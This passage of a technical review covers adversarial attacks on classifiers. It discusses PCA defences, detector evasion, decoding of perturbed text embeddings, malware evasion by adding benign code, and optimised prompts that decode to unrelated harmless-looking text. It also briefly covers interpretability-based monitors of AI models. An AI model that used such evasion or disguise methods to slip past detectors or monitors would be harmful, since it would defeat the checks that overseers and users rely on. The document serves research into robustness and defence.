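Full-rank PCA keeps every component on which some training email has a non-zero score. In the example, these are v and (0, 0, 1). The remaining direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, separates "free" from "winner", but those words always occur together in the training emails, so every training email scores zero on it. Even full-rank PCA therefore maps an email containing only "free" and one containing only "winner" to the same point.

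This costs an ordinary linear filter nothing. Suppose the filter's weights w minimise

(1/n) Σ L(wᵀxᵢ, yᵢ) + (λ/2)‖w‖²

Any weight vector w is a sum u + r, where u is a weighted sum of the training emails and r is at right angles to all of them. Then wᵀxᵢ = uᵀxᵢ for every training email xᵢ, so r has no effect on the loss. But ‖w‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖r‖², so any nonzero r increases the penalty. The best filter therefore has r = 0, and its weights are a weighted sum of the training emails. Full-rank PCA keeps all such sums, so a filter trained on the PCA scores gives every email, old or new, the same result as one trained on the words.

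In the example, the best weights have the form a(1, 1, 0) + b(0, 0, 1), so "free" and "winner" get the same weight with or without PCA. The filter therefore could not have used the distinction between the two words that the map discards.

The argument requires a penalty on the squared length of w and a map that leaves lengths alone. Bhagoji, Cullina and colleagues (2017), in *Enhancing Robustness of Machine Learning Systems via Data Transformations*, work out what happens to an SVM if an invertible matrix B transforms the data first. The loss stays the same and the penalty becomes

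½ wᵀ(BᵀB)⁻¹w

If B only rotates the data, BᵀB is the identity matrix and the penalty doesn't change. (The printed formula has BBᵀ, which makes no difference for a rotation.) If B also stretches some components and shrinks others, it penalizes some weights less than others, and the filter changes even though the map has discarded nothing.

Brückner and Scheffer apply the same argument to their game, but it is less certain there because ‖w‖² also determines how far the adversary moves each email, so a longer w isn't always worse for the learner. However, a numerical search that starts at r = 0 stays there, because the gradient with respect to r is zero at that point. This would explain why they got the same solution with and without PCA.

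In a full-rank map, as in the 2011 game, the adversary shifts the spam along the filter's weight vector, so the change is easy to convert back into words. If the weights are (1, 1, −1) and the adversary subtracts 0.3 times this vector from the spam (1, 1, 0), the result is (0.7, 0.7, 0.3), which has less of both spam words and a little of "meeting".

In a real filter, the adversary's move spreads such fractions over nearly every word in the training emails, because the filter's weight vector is a weighted sum of those emails. Words that appear in none of them have a weight of exactly zero, so the adversary never adds them, but a real spammer trying to get past the filter may well use such a word.

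### What dropping components adds

Truncated PCA keeps only the largest components. In the example it drops (0, 0, 1), and with it the word "meeting", the only word in the training set that marks legitimate mail. PCA ranks directions by how much the emails vary along them, regardless of which emails are spam. A rare word contributes little variance, so truncation can drop it even when it is a better clue than a common one.

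The effect of discarding a word on security depends on the filter's input. If the filter uses only the kept score, a spammer gains nothing by adding "meeting", so discarding the word blocks this attack. A filter that applied weights (1, 1, −1) to the words themselves would be vulnerable, because adding "meeting" lowers the spam's score from 2 to 1.

The effect is the opposite if the filter uses the words and only the simulated adversary is confined to the kept component. Training never includes spam with "meeting" added, so the filter can put a large negative weight on that word without any penalty from the simulated attacks. A real spammer can exploit this by adding the word.

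Truncation also makes changes harder to read. The email "free winner meeting" reconstructs to (1, 1, 0), so "meeting" disappears before the adversary has done anything. A better method is to leave the original email as it is and add only the adversary's move:

x′ = x + V(z′ − z)

Here z and z′ are the PCA scores before and after the attack, and the columns of V are the kept components. Lowering this email's score from 1.414 to 0.707 then gives (0.5, 0.5, 1), which keeps "meeting" but still doesn't show which of the other two words the adversary deleted.

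### Nonlinear kernels

With linear PCA, every mapped point can be turned back into some amount, possibly fractional, of each word. Kernel PCA with a nonlinear kernel doesn't guarantee this, because it first maps the inputs into a space that can have infinitely many dimensions and then finds the principal components there. *Kernel PCA and De-Noising in Feature Spaces* (Mika, Schölkopf and colleagues, 1998) explains why a point in such a space may have no preimage, meaning no input that maps to it, even if fractional inputs are allowed.

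The kernel is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/c), which Biggio and colleagues' poisoning attack also uses. It turns each input into a bell-shaped bump centred on that input, and a smaller c makes the bump narrower. The mapped space also contains all weighted sums of bumps, but only a single bump has a preimage, an input that maps to it. An adversary that moves freely in this space will almost always end up at a sum of several bumps, which can't be turned back into an input.

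One can only find an approximate preimage, an input whose bump is as close as possible to the mixture. For the point halfway between the mapped emails "free" and "winner", the closest bump with c = 2 belongs to (0.5, 0.5, 0), but it is not an exact match. With c = 0.5, two inputs are equally close, roughly (0.98, 0.02, 0) and (0.02, 0.98, 0), and a search finds one or the other depending on where it starts. The change attributed to the adversary therefore depends partly on the settings of the kernel and the search.

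Mika and colleagues search for a preimage by repeatedly averaging the training inputs, weighting those near the current guess more heavily. The method can become numerically unstable and then has to restart from another guess. Kwok and Tsang (2004), in *The Pre-Image Problem in Kernel Methods*, find a preimage without repeated guessing. They calculate the distances from the mapped point to its ten nearest mapped training examples, convert these into distances between raw inputs, and find the input that fits them best. They compare this to locating an object from its distances to satellites. On noisy images of handwritten digits, their method gave clearer results than Mika's, which failed to converge when they adapted it to a polynomial kernel. They also warn that some preimages, such as those of cluster centres, may not resemble the data.

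Both papers mainly test how well kernel PCA removes noise, but identifying a small change by an adversary requires an exact reconstruction of the changed point. Mika and colleagues found that kernel PCA removed noise from digits better than linear PCA, by a factor of 1.2 or 1.6 depending on the kind of noise, when each method used its best number of components. However, linear PCA reproduced particular digits more accurately once it had more than about ten components. Kernel PCA tended to return a typical "3" instead of the "3" they had put in, and the typical one may have lost the adversary's change.

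### PCA as a defence

Several researchers tried PCA as a defense against attacks because a filter ignores the components it drops. This works best if attackers rely mostly on low-variance components.

Bhagoji and colleagues give a reason why discarding low-variance components might make a classifier harder to attack. Suppose the data have a standard deviation of 1 along one component and 0.1 along another. If both are to affect a linear classifier's output equally, the second needs a weight ten times as large. A change of a given size along the second component then shifts the output ten times as far, so an attacker gains most by moving there. Dropping such components should greatly reduce the attacker's influence while removing only a little of the information the classifier uses.

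They tested this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, and on smartphone sensor readings from people walking, sitting or lying down. The attackers knew about the defence and changed the original pixels or readings. Attack size is the length of the change, with pixel values between 0 and 1:

| Data and classifier | Components kept | Accuracy without attack (%) | Attack size | Attacks that succeed (%) |
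|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, linear SVM | 80 of 784 | 91.5 → 90.6 | 0.5 | 99.0 → 19.8 |
| Digits, small neural network | 40 of 784 | 97.5 → 96.7 | 1.0 | 65 → 29.5 |
| Sensor readings, linear SVM | 70 of 561 | 96.7 → 94.4 | 0.5 | 77.3 → 48.3 |

These are large reductions for a small loss of accuracy. However, Bhagoji and colleagues got similar protection from a map that keeps all the components but shrinks those with low variance, so that the classifier needs even larger weights to use them. This map lowered the success rate of one-step attacks of size 1.5 on the neural network from 72.4% to 34.4%, compared with 39.2% for PCA, and accuracy without an attack was also slightly higher than with PCA. The protection seems to come mainly from making low-variance components harder for the classifier to use.

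Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used the same components to detect attacks. They divided each PCA score by its standard deviation, which magnifies small movements along low-variance components, and measured how widely the scores varied across the last components. On MNIST, this measure separated altered images from clean ones perfectly. On two sets of colour photographs, altered images had a higher value than clean ones in 100% of comparisons for one-step attacks and about 92% to 93% for attacks in several smaller steps. They tried and failed to generate attacks on MNIST that would pass the detector, but warned that later attacks might bypass it completely.

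Within about a year, Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, traced the MNIST result to the borders of the images. The digits are centered, so the pixels around the edge are almost always zero. The last 74 components consist largely of these pixels and together account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance. Hendrycks and Gimpel's MNIST detector used components 700 to 784, so it was mostly detecting changes to the border. This probably also explains why some of their altered images were more than ten billion standard deviations from normal. An attacker can avoid detection by leaving the border unchanged.

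Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack, which searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, and found no detectable difference on CIFAR-10, one of the photograph collections on which the detector had seemed to work. They could also confine their changes to the first components, where the detector would not find them.

Carlini and Wagner then tested whether PCA could make the classifier itself more robust, training 26 small networks on between 9 and 784 components. Fooling the network with 25 components took changes nearly three times as large as fooling the one with all 784, which agrees with Bhagoji and colleagues' finding that PCA helps. But the 25-component network was less accurate and easier to fool than almost any ordinary convolutional network, a type that looks for local patterns in an image. A convolutional network can't use PCA scores directly because they have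 no spatial layout, so Carlini and Wagner projected the images onto the kept components and converted them back into images first. The convolutional network was no more robust than without PCA. Bhagoji and colleagues had also found only a marginal benefit for such networks.

PCA can therefore help a simple classifier, but the benefit disappears with a better one. The idea survives in more specialised forms. *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) again looks for attacks in the least significant components. Its mathematical argument assumes that the perturbation is independent of the data, which is false when an attacker confines the perturbation to the main components. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (2021) accepts that compression is a poor defence for image classifiers, which need detailed information, and applies it to a model that only has to recognise one class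 and flag everything else, where losing detail does less harm.

These defences mostly used PCA without adversarial training. Rao, Lakshminarayanan and Rajkumar (2025), in *Interpreting Adversarial Attacks and Defences using Architectures with Enhanced Interpretability*, combined the two. Their networks contain gates that open or close depending on which side of a flat boundary an input lies. Adversarial training moved these boundaries away from the data, so attacks flipped fewer gates. PCA instead finds the flat subspace closest to the data. Adding a PCA layer at the front of the network made adversarially trained models markedly less accurate on both clean and attacked images, even though the researchers had widened the other layers to compensate for the smaller input. The weights of adversarially trained networks were also less closely aligned with the main components than those of ordinary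 networks.

The different kinds of attack may explain why PCA helped in 2017 and did harm here. Rao and colleagues allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.3, which over 784 pixels can add up to a change of length 8.4, far more than the attacks in the table above. An attacker with that much freedom can do plenty of damage in the components PCA keeps, without needing the low-variance ones. The experiment also has a weak baseline, since without PCA their fully connected network classified only 66.4% of clean digits correctly after adversarial training, compared with 97.7% after ordinary training.

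### Replacing one word with another

Spammers can often replace a suspicious word with an equivalent one, an option that the image experiments don't cover. *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2014) examines how this affects filters that use a limited number of features. The usual cost function counts replacing "money" with "cash" as two changes, a deletion and an addition. Li and Vorobeychik instead group interchangeable words and assign zero cost to replacements within a group. The spammer's costs then fall sharply, and they fall further as the groups get larger.

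Li and Vorobeychik trained four kinds of classifier on two email collections and a set of internet advertisements. They ranked features by how differently they occurred in the two classes, kept between 5 and 1,000 of them, and then let a simulated attacker rewrite the malicious items. The best number of features, beyond which accuracy stops improving, was generally higher with an attacker than in ordinary training. When much of the mail was malicious, evasion could account for most of the errors, and word substitution made the problem worse. If a filter checks only a few words, a spammer only has to replace those, and the replacements are probably not among the words it checks.

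This result is about feature selection, which keeps some words and ignores the rest. It doesn't directly apply to PCA, which keeps weighted sums that can include every word. In the three-word example, PCA gives some protection against substitution, because replacing "free" with "winner" in a one-word email leaves the score unchanged.

Li and Vorobeychik's own remedy similarly replaces each group of interchangeable words with a single feature that records whether any of them is present. But PCA groups words that occur together, whereas synonyms often occur in place of one another. If the spammer changes "free winner" to "free champion", and no training email contains "champion", the PCA score falls from 1.414 to 0.707, but a feature covering both "winner" and "champion" would not change.

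In the same paper and in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (2018), Li and Vorobeychik also propose a way to train against the attacker using only possible bags of words. They use a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The adversary picks from a list of actual word vectors. Listing them all would be impossible, so the method starts with a few, trains a filter, adds the attacks that work best against it, and repeats.

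The mixed-integer program is still slow, so the 2014 version represents all spammers by 100 typical ones, each the average of a cluster of messages. These averages contain fractions of words, although the attacks don't. The 2018 paper adds a simpler method, which attacks the filter, adds the altered messages to the training data and retrains, repeating these steps until no new attacks appear. If this process ends, the filter minimises an upper bound on the loss under attack. The simpler method performed nearly as well as the mixed-integer program and could handle much larger problems. Neither method needs a decoding step, because every altered message is a list of whole words.

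## Whether changes to embeddings can be read back as words

PCA's reconstruction formula gives an amount for every named word, though the amounts may be fractions. Embeddings have no such formula, so finding out what the adversary changed requires a decoder. Researchers have built several that can work very well on vectors that come from real text, but an adversary's vectors usually do not come from real text.

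### The nearest word

The simplest decoder replaces each perturbed vector with the word whose embedding is closest. Suppose a filter uses embeddings with two coordinates and knows four words: "recover" at (1, 1), "account" at (1, −1), "thanks" at (−1, 1) and "order" at (−1, −1). A message's score is the sum of its words' first coordinates, and a positive score means spam. "Recover account, thanks" scores 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the filter blocks it. The adversary then moves each word by 0.4 to the left:

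| Word | Perturbed vector | Nearest word (distance) | Next nearest (distance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| recover | (0.6, 1) | recover (0.4) | thanks (1.6) |
| account | (0.6, −1) | account (0.4) | order (1.6) |
| thanks | (−1.4, 1) | thanks (0.4) | order (2.0) |

The score falls to −0.2 and the message passes the filter. But every vector is still closest to the word it started from, so the decoder returns "Recover account, thanks", which the filter would block.

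Longer texts make this easier, because many tiny moves add up. In a 240-word message, the adversary could move each word by only 0.005 and still lower the score by 1.2.

Real adversarial training uses moves of this kind. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text*, ran the standard attack on film reviews and limited the length of the whole perturbation to 5. Spread evenly over 240 words, about the average for these reviews, that is 5/√240, or about 0.32, per word. An embedding with 256 coordinates, each with a variance of about 1, has a typical length of 16. Barham and Feizi (2019), in *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text*, compared three ways of perturbing such embeddings and found that, with the best settings for each, the perturbed vectors tended to stay closest to the original word. Replacing each vector with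 its nearest word would therefore mostly return the original review.

### Moving towards real words

A decoder can also look at the direction of a move and ignore where it ends. An unrestricted perturbation usually points towards no word in particular, so Sato and colleagues build perturbations out of directions that do. For a word with embedding e, the direction towards word k of the vocabulary is

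d_k = (e_k − e)/‖e_k − e‖

and the perturbation is a weighted sum of these directions:

r = Σ α_k d_k

The adversary chooses the weights α rather than r itself. It uses the same one-step formula as the standard attack, α = εg/‖g‖, where g is now the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. Each word's weight is therefore proportional to how fast the loss rises as the embedding moves towards that word. To decode the perturbation, one picks the word with the largest weight.

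In the four-word example, the attack is meant to move "recover" to the left. "Thanks" lies exactly in that direction and gets a weight of 1, "order" lies diagonally below and to the left and gets 0.71, and "account" gets 0. The weighted sum points along (−1.5, −0.5), so the vector moves mostly towards "thanks" and partly towards "order", but the decoder returns only "thanks".

The formula alone restricts perturbations very little. A vocabulary of tens of thousands of words supplies far more directions than an embedding has coordinates, so a weighted sum of them can produce almost any perturbation. The main restriction comes from using only the nearest words, which Sato and colleagues did to save computation. With the nearest ten, for example, each word's perturbation can vary in at most ten dimensions instead of 256.

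They expected this to make training less effective, but it mostly didn't. The table shows error rates in percent on test data:

| Texts | No attack | Any direction | Towards words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 7.05 | 6.12 | 6.08 |
| Product reviews (Elec) | 6.24 | 5.94 | 5.58 |
| Short film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 17.36 | 15.84 | 14.24 |
| News stories (RCV1) | 12.01 | 10.93 | 10.07 |
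| Encyclopaedia pages (DBpedia) | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

On a sixth task, finding grammatical errors in English learners' writing, the two kinds of attack did equally well.

The evidence that people can read the perturbations consists of examples. In a positive review, the restricted attack pushed "better" towards "worse". In a learner's sentence that wrongly used "practise", it pushed that word towards "play", the right correction. Sato and colleagues also decoded unrestricted perturbations by finding the closest word direction. This gave "UNFORTUNETELY" for "practise" and "Analyze" for the end-of-text marker.

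The restricted readings look more sensible, partly because the method can only select from a word's nearest neighbours, which tend to be plausible replacements whatever the adversary does. A better test is to make the replacement in the text and run the classifier again. Sato and colleagues show a few cases where the replacement changed the classifier's verdict. Changing "this sorry movie" to "that sorry movie" turned a negative verdict into a positive one, although the meaning stayed the same. They don't report how often such replacements succeed.

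Reading the changes as words also points to a possible problem with the training. A review with "worse" in place of "better" may no longer be positive, but adversarial training keeps the original label. If the vector moved all the way to "worse", the example would teach the classifier to call a negative review positive, but it moves only part of the way, which may be too little to change the meaning. It is hard to say what a review means when one of its words lies a tenth of the way from "better" to "worse", so the replacement word alone doesn't show how much the adversary changed.

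### One neighbour at a time

Barham and Feizi object that the weights in this method can be negative, so that the adversary moves a word away from its neighbours. In the four-word example, this happens to "thanks". The adversary pushes it further left, where there are no words, by moving it away from "recover" and "account", and no word replacement corresponds to this move.

Their own method first computes the unrestricted perturbation rᵢ for each word i. It then finds the neighbour whose direction u (a vector of length one) best matches rᵢ, and keeps only the part of the move that points that way:

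r̂ᵢ = (rᵢ·u)u

Finally, it ranks the words by the size of their perturbations and sets all but the largest to zero. In the main experiment it kept a quarter of them. (The printed algorithm scales every word's raw move to the same length, which would leave nothing to rank. Barham and Feizi presumably mean to scale the perturbation of the text as a whole, as in their earlier formula.)

In the example, "recover" moves 0.4 towards "thanks", "account" moves 0.4 towards "order", and "thanks" stays where it is because no neighbour lies to its left. The score falls only to 0.2, so the filter still blocks the message. If the adversary may move only one word, such as "recover", that word must move more than halfway to "thanks" before the message gets through, and by then its nearest word has changed too. Here the strict limits make the words read back from the embeddings match the effect on the filter,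 but they also weaken the attack at any given size. Barham and Feizi compensated by setting the step size ε to 25, compared with 5 for the unrestricted attack and 15 for Sato and colleagues' version.

They tested all three on IMDB film reviews. They also measured perplexity, which is low when a language model predicts a text well.

| Attack used in training | Test error (%) | Perplexity of attacked reviews |
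|---|---|---|
| None | 7.31 | 117.93 (unaltered) |
| Any direction | 6.42 | 122.53 |
| Towards several neighbours | 6.42 | 123.86 |
| Towards one neighbour, a quarter of words | 6.46 | 119.02 |

The sparse method loses almost no accuracy, at least in the best of five or more runs, which the table reports. Sato and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. When they moved each word only in its single best direction, the error on IMDB was 6.64%, so the training lost more than half its benefit. They don't mention dropping the weaker moves or using a larger step, which may explain the difference.

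The perplexity figures are weaker evidence of readability than they seem. An attack that leaves three quarters of the words unchanged will raise perplexity less than one that changes more of them. The gaps are also so small that perplexity was probably computed on the perturbed vectors, not the decoded texts, since replacing most words of a review should raise it far more. Barham and Feizi also print attacked reviews side by side, and the ones from their own attack are the easiest to follow. Neither paper tests the decoded words on people, for instance by asking them to use the words to predict the classifier's output.

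### Recovering a text from its embedding

These methods need one vector per word. In Benfield and colleagues' BERT model, the adversary moves a single vector that represents a whole email, so a decoder has to produce the entire text at once.

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, showed that this is often possible for real texts. Their system, Vec2Text, looks for the text x̂ that maximises

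cos(φ(x̂), v)

where v is the vector to decode and φ is the embedding model. One network makes a first guess. A second network receives the guess, its embedding, the target v and the difference between the two vectors, and writes a better guess. The system embeds the new guess and repeats the step. For a sentence about the German painter Nabo Gass, the first guess had the wrong birthplace and date of birth and a cosine of 0.85. The fourth was exact.

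Vec2Text recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, using 50 rounds of correction and a search over several candidates in each round. For an OpenAI embedding model, it recovered 61% of passages of up to 32 tokens, but only 8% of longer ones, which averaged 81 tokens. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) reports tests of the system retrained for newer commercial models, on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five rounds and no search over several candidates. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, it recovered 24.5% of general instructions and 47.4% of health-related ones, perhaps because the health-related ones repeat phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". The rates for a Mistral model were 18.5% and 31.6%.

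Even on real text, such a decoder may not be accurate enough to identify a small attack. Vec2Text turned the name "Rhona Arntson" in a clinical note into "Rhona Arpson", although nobody had altered the vector. If a decoded email differs from the original by one word, either the adversary or the decoder may have caused the difference.

Perturbed vectors are even harder to decode. Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each coordinate of an embedding. Searches based on the embeddings worked almost as well as before, but the score for overlap between decoded and original texts fell to 13% of its previous value. These embeddings have 768 coordinates and a length of 1, so the noise had a length of about 0.28 and turned the vector by about 15 degrees. Benfield and colleagues' loosest limit, a cosine of 0.9, allows a turn of 26 degrees. Morris and colleagues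 point out that a decoder trained on noisy vectors might cope better, and an adversary's perturbation is not random noise. But perturbing a vector also removes the decoder's way of checking its answer. When the vector comes from a real text, a cosine of 1 between it and the embedding of the guess confirms that the guess is right. If no text has the perturbed vector as its embedding, no guess can reach 1, but the decoder still produces a sentence.

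### Every text has its own point

A more recent result seems to promise perfect decoding. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that the language models behind most chatbots almost certainly give every prompt its own hidden state. A map is injective if it never sends two different inputs to the same point. If r(s) is the final hidden state at the last token of prompt s, the theorem states that

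s ≠ s′ implies r(s) ≠ r(s′)

with probability one over the random numbers that initialise the model.

The proof treats the distance between two prompts' hidden states as a function of the model's parameters. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing parameters that separate any two given prompts. Random initialisation therefore has zero probability of giving two different prompts the same hidden state. They also show that training preserves this property, because a finite number of training steps cannot map a region with volume into a set with none.

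To test this, they compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs for each model, and found no two the same. They also built a decoder, SIPIT, which needs the hidden states at every position of one layer. The first state depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries tokens until one reproduces that state, then keeps the token and moves on to the second. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average.

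So the model loses no information about the prompt. But an adversary's vectors still may not be readable as words, because an injective map can leave most points without a preimage. If a map sends three words to the numbers 0, 1 and 5, for example, a decoder can recover the word behind 5, but there is no word behind 0.3 to recover. A model with a limited context has a finite number of possible prompts, so their points fill no volume, and a random small step away from one of them will not land on another. GPT-2 Small has about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. Halving the range of each of its 768 coordinates divides the space into about 10²³¹ cells, so nearly all of them contain no such prompt.

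The theorem also doesn't cover the perturbed embeddings that an adversary might feed into the model. Some components of the network map different vectors to the same output, as normalisation steps do when they remove differences in scale. Nikolaou and colleagues prove only that this almost never happens with two actual prompts.

SIPIT's most important property for adversarial training is that it tolerates some error in the hidden states. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the hidden states that two different next tokens would produce after the same preceding text. If the error at each position is smaller than Δ/2, SIPIT still returns the original prompt. This helps with recovering a leaked prompt, but it makes attacks within this limit unreadable, as in the four-word example, because the decoder removes the adversary's change as if it were an error.

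### Prompts that read as something else

An optimised vector can also decode to fluent text that has nothing to do with its effect. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, studied continuous prompts, which are sequences of vectors that researchers optimise and place before a model's input to make it perform a task. They wanted to know whether such a prompt could do its job while decoding to an unrelated text of their choice. They minimised

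ℓ(p) + γ‖p − E‖²/L

where ℓ is the loss on the task, p is the prompt, E holds the embeddings of the chosen text and L is its length in tokens. The decoder picks the word whose embedding has the largest dot product with each vector.

The experiments used GPT-2 Large, five classification tasks and 62 texts, of which 32 were instructions for other tasks and 30 were random passages. The overlap score in the table measures how many words the decoded prompt shares with the chosen text.

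| Task | Accuracy without the restriction (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes (SST-2) | 92.4 | 91.9 | 98.1 |
| Film reviews, five classes (SST-5) | 50.3 | 49.3 | 94.2 |
| News topics (AGNews) | 88.1 | 87.3 | 97.4 |
| Subjective or objective (Subj) | 90.5 | 89.2 | 95.9 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 88.0 | 86.0 | 86.1 |

One prompt for rating film reviews decoded, word for word, to a line of computer code that limits a number to a given range. Prompts that decoded to a correct description of the task were no more accurate than prompts that decoded to irrelevant text. The loss of accuracy shrank with model size, from 1.2% in the smallest version of GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest. Only very short prompts could not be made to match a chosen text closely while staying accurate; with four tokens, the overlap stayed below 60%.

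Khashabi and colleagues explain this by how the decoder divides the embedding space. Each word has one region, which contains infinitely many vectors. They prove this for nearest-neighbour decoding under any measure of distance. A deep network can respond very differently to vectors in the same region, so knowing which word a vector decodes to tells us little about how the network will respond. They warn that a company could use this to pass off a harmful prompt as a harmless one.

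The researchers deliberately steered their prompts, which aren't adversarial perturbations, towards the chosen texts. A simulated adversary doesn't need to do this, because it starts at a real text and can move only a short distance from it. The experiment shows how much a model's behaviour can vary among vectors that all decode to the same words, which explains why a small attack can be effective without changing the decoded words.

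The results on inversion and on continuous prompts are therefore compatible. A good enough decoder can recover the text behind a vector that came from real text, but a vector that an adversary has moved usually has no correct decoding for any decoder to find. One can still describe what the moved vector does to the model, but that requires a different kind of tool.

### Describing internal activity

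A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's hidden state h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Here b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a direction called a feature, and fᵢ is its strength, which is zero for most features. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strong. To read a perturbation δ, one could compare the strengths for h and h + δ and list the features that changed. The list would be more like "less about fraud, more about delivery" than the name of a replaced word. It could also be incomplete, because the decomposition is approximate. The features are learned from hidden states of ordinary text, so they may leave part of an unusual perturbation unexplained.

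In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) trained copies of GPT-2 Small on a billion tokens, with and without attacks on the token embeddings, and fitted a sparse autoencoder with 12,288 features to each. Reconstruction error was 2.65% lower for the adversarially trained model's hidden states. On a task in which the model has to choose the correct one of two names, 1,196 features were active in the adversarially trained model, compared with 1,612 in the ordinary model.

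Elimadi also looked for the smallest set of internal connections that reproduces each model's behaviour on this task. Reproducing 95% of the behaviour took 2,000 connections in the adversarially trained model and 16,000 in the ordinary one, but reproducing 70% took 1,000 in the adversarially trained model and only 512 in the ordinary one. Training on unreadable perturbations may therefore produce a model that is somewhat easier to analyse, but the experiment did not try to read the perturbations themselves.

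Other tools turn hidden states into words. The Jacobian lens, from Anthropic's interpretability team, uses average gradients to estimate which tokens a hidden state makes the model more likely to produce. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that discards groups of hidden states with poor readings and filters out spurious tokens. They present it as preliminary work. At each layer the lens is a single linear map M, so

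M(h + δ) − Mh = Mδ

and one could apply it to the perturbation alone to get a list of tokens that the attack promotes or suppresses. But M is an average over ordinary text, and an adversary looks for directions in which the model behaves unusually.

Some translators go further and describe a hidden state in sentences. Like Vec2Text, they can produce fluent text for any vector, even one that has no meaning. One way to check them would be to replace a word in a real text and see whether the translator describes the change, then repeat the test with vectors partway between the original word and its replacement.

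Interpretability researchers have become more interested in such partial tools. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains why Google DeepMind's team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text looks tractable, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it. The team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Reading a perturbation is probably harder than monitoring, because it requires describing a small difference between two nearly identical states, while a monitor only has to detect that something is wrong.

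## Whether training on changes that no real input could produce protects against real attacks

Training on a perturbation that nobody can read, and that no real email could produce, may still be useful if the resulting filter also resists the emails spammers can actually send. If the simulated adversary can reach every point that a real attack can reach, training should protect against all real attacks, but it will probably make the filter less accurate, because the filter also has to resist changes that never happen. Training gives no guarantee against real attacks that the simulated adversary misses.

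### When the simulated attacks include the real ones

Let R be the set of emails that a spammer could send in place of a given spam message, and φ(R) the set of their mapped points. Let S be the set of mapped points that the simulated adversary may choose. If φ(R) lies entirely inside S, then

max_{v ∈ φ(R)} L(θ, v, y) ≤ max_{v ∈ S} L(θ, v, y)

The left side is the most damage a real spammer can do to a filter with parameters θ, and adversarial training tries to lower the right side. Unreachable points in S can only raise the right side, so they don't weaken the guarantee.

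Suppose a map gives every email two coordinates, with a spam message at (0, 0) and a legitimate email at (4, 0). The spammer has three possible rewrites:

| Rewrite | Mapped point | Distance from the original |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | 1.4 |
| B | (2, −1) | 2.2 |
| C | (1, 5) | 5.1 |

If S is a disc of radius 2.3 around the spam, it contains A and B but not C. A filter that blocks all emails whose first coordinate is below 3 withstands every attack in the disc, and so does one that blocks all emails whose coordinates add up to less than 3.5. Both let the legitimate email through, but only the first blocks C. A filter that withstands every attack in S may therefore also block attacks outside it, but only by luck.

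A disc large enough to contain C also contains the legitimate email. No filter can block the whole disc and let that email through, so training produces a compromise, even though the first filter handles all five emails correctly. The conflict comes from the shape of S, which extends as far towards legitimate mail as towards C.

Which prediction holds therefore depends on the size, shape and centre of S. The attack used in training also has to find the worst points in S, and the resulting robustness has to carry over from the training emails to new ones.

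Pierazzi and colleagues prove a version of the coverage argument. They show that a real attack can succeed only if some change to the vector succeeds while obeying the constraints on real objects, for instance that an attacker can add certain features but not remove them.

### From a changed vector to a working program

Most of the direct evidence comes from work on malware (malicious software), where the feature map turns a program or document into a vector of named features, such as the system functions it calls. People can therefore read a changed vector, unlike a changed embedding, but it may not match any working program.

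The inverse feature-mapping problem is the task of finding an object whose feature vector matches the one an attack produced. If the map from objects to features is differentiable, an attacker can use its gradient to work out how to change the object. Maps from programs to features usually aren't differentiable, so the attacker has to try edits to the program and check how each one affects the vector.

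Such changes rarely have only the intended effect. Suppose the attacker wants to add a feature that records a call to a certain system function. The call needs valid parameters, and the program has to import the code that contains the function. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra features that come with these additions side-effect features. If z is the original program, z′ the modified one, δ the intended change and η the side effects, then

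φ(z′) = φ(z) + δ + η

The side effects don't follow the gradient, so they may help or hinder the attacker. If δ was already the strongest change the constraints allow, the side effects can't make the attack stronger. But they can make the total change longer, which can put a real attack outside a ball that was meant to contain it.

A limit on distance suits malware poorly. A program can gain a lot of extra code and still do its job, whereas changes to a photograph have to be small if it is to look the same. Pierazzi and colleagues added code from harmless Android apps to malicious ones. The modified apps evaded both a standard detector and a hardened version, which spreads its weights over more features so that an attacker has to change more of them.

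### Malicious PDFs

*Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2017) tested whether training on changed vectors protects against changed files, using four detectors of malicious PDFs. SL2013 and its successor Hidost record which of many possible paths through a document's internal objects are present. The other two are versions of PDFRate, which uses 135 properties such as file size and keyword counts. One version uses the actual values, and the other records only whether each value is zero.

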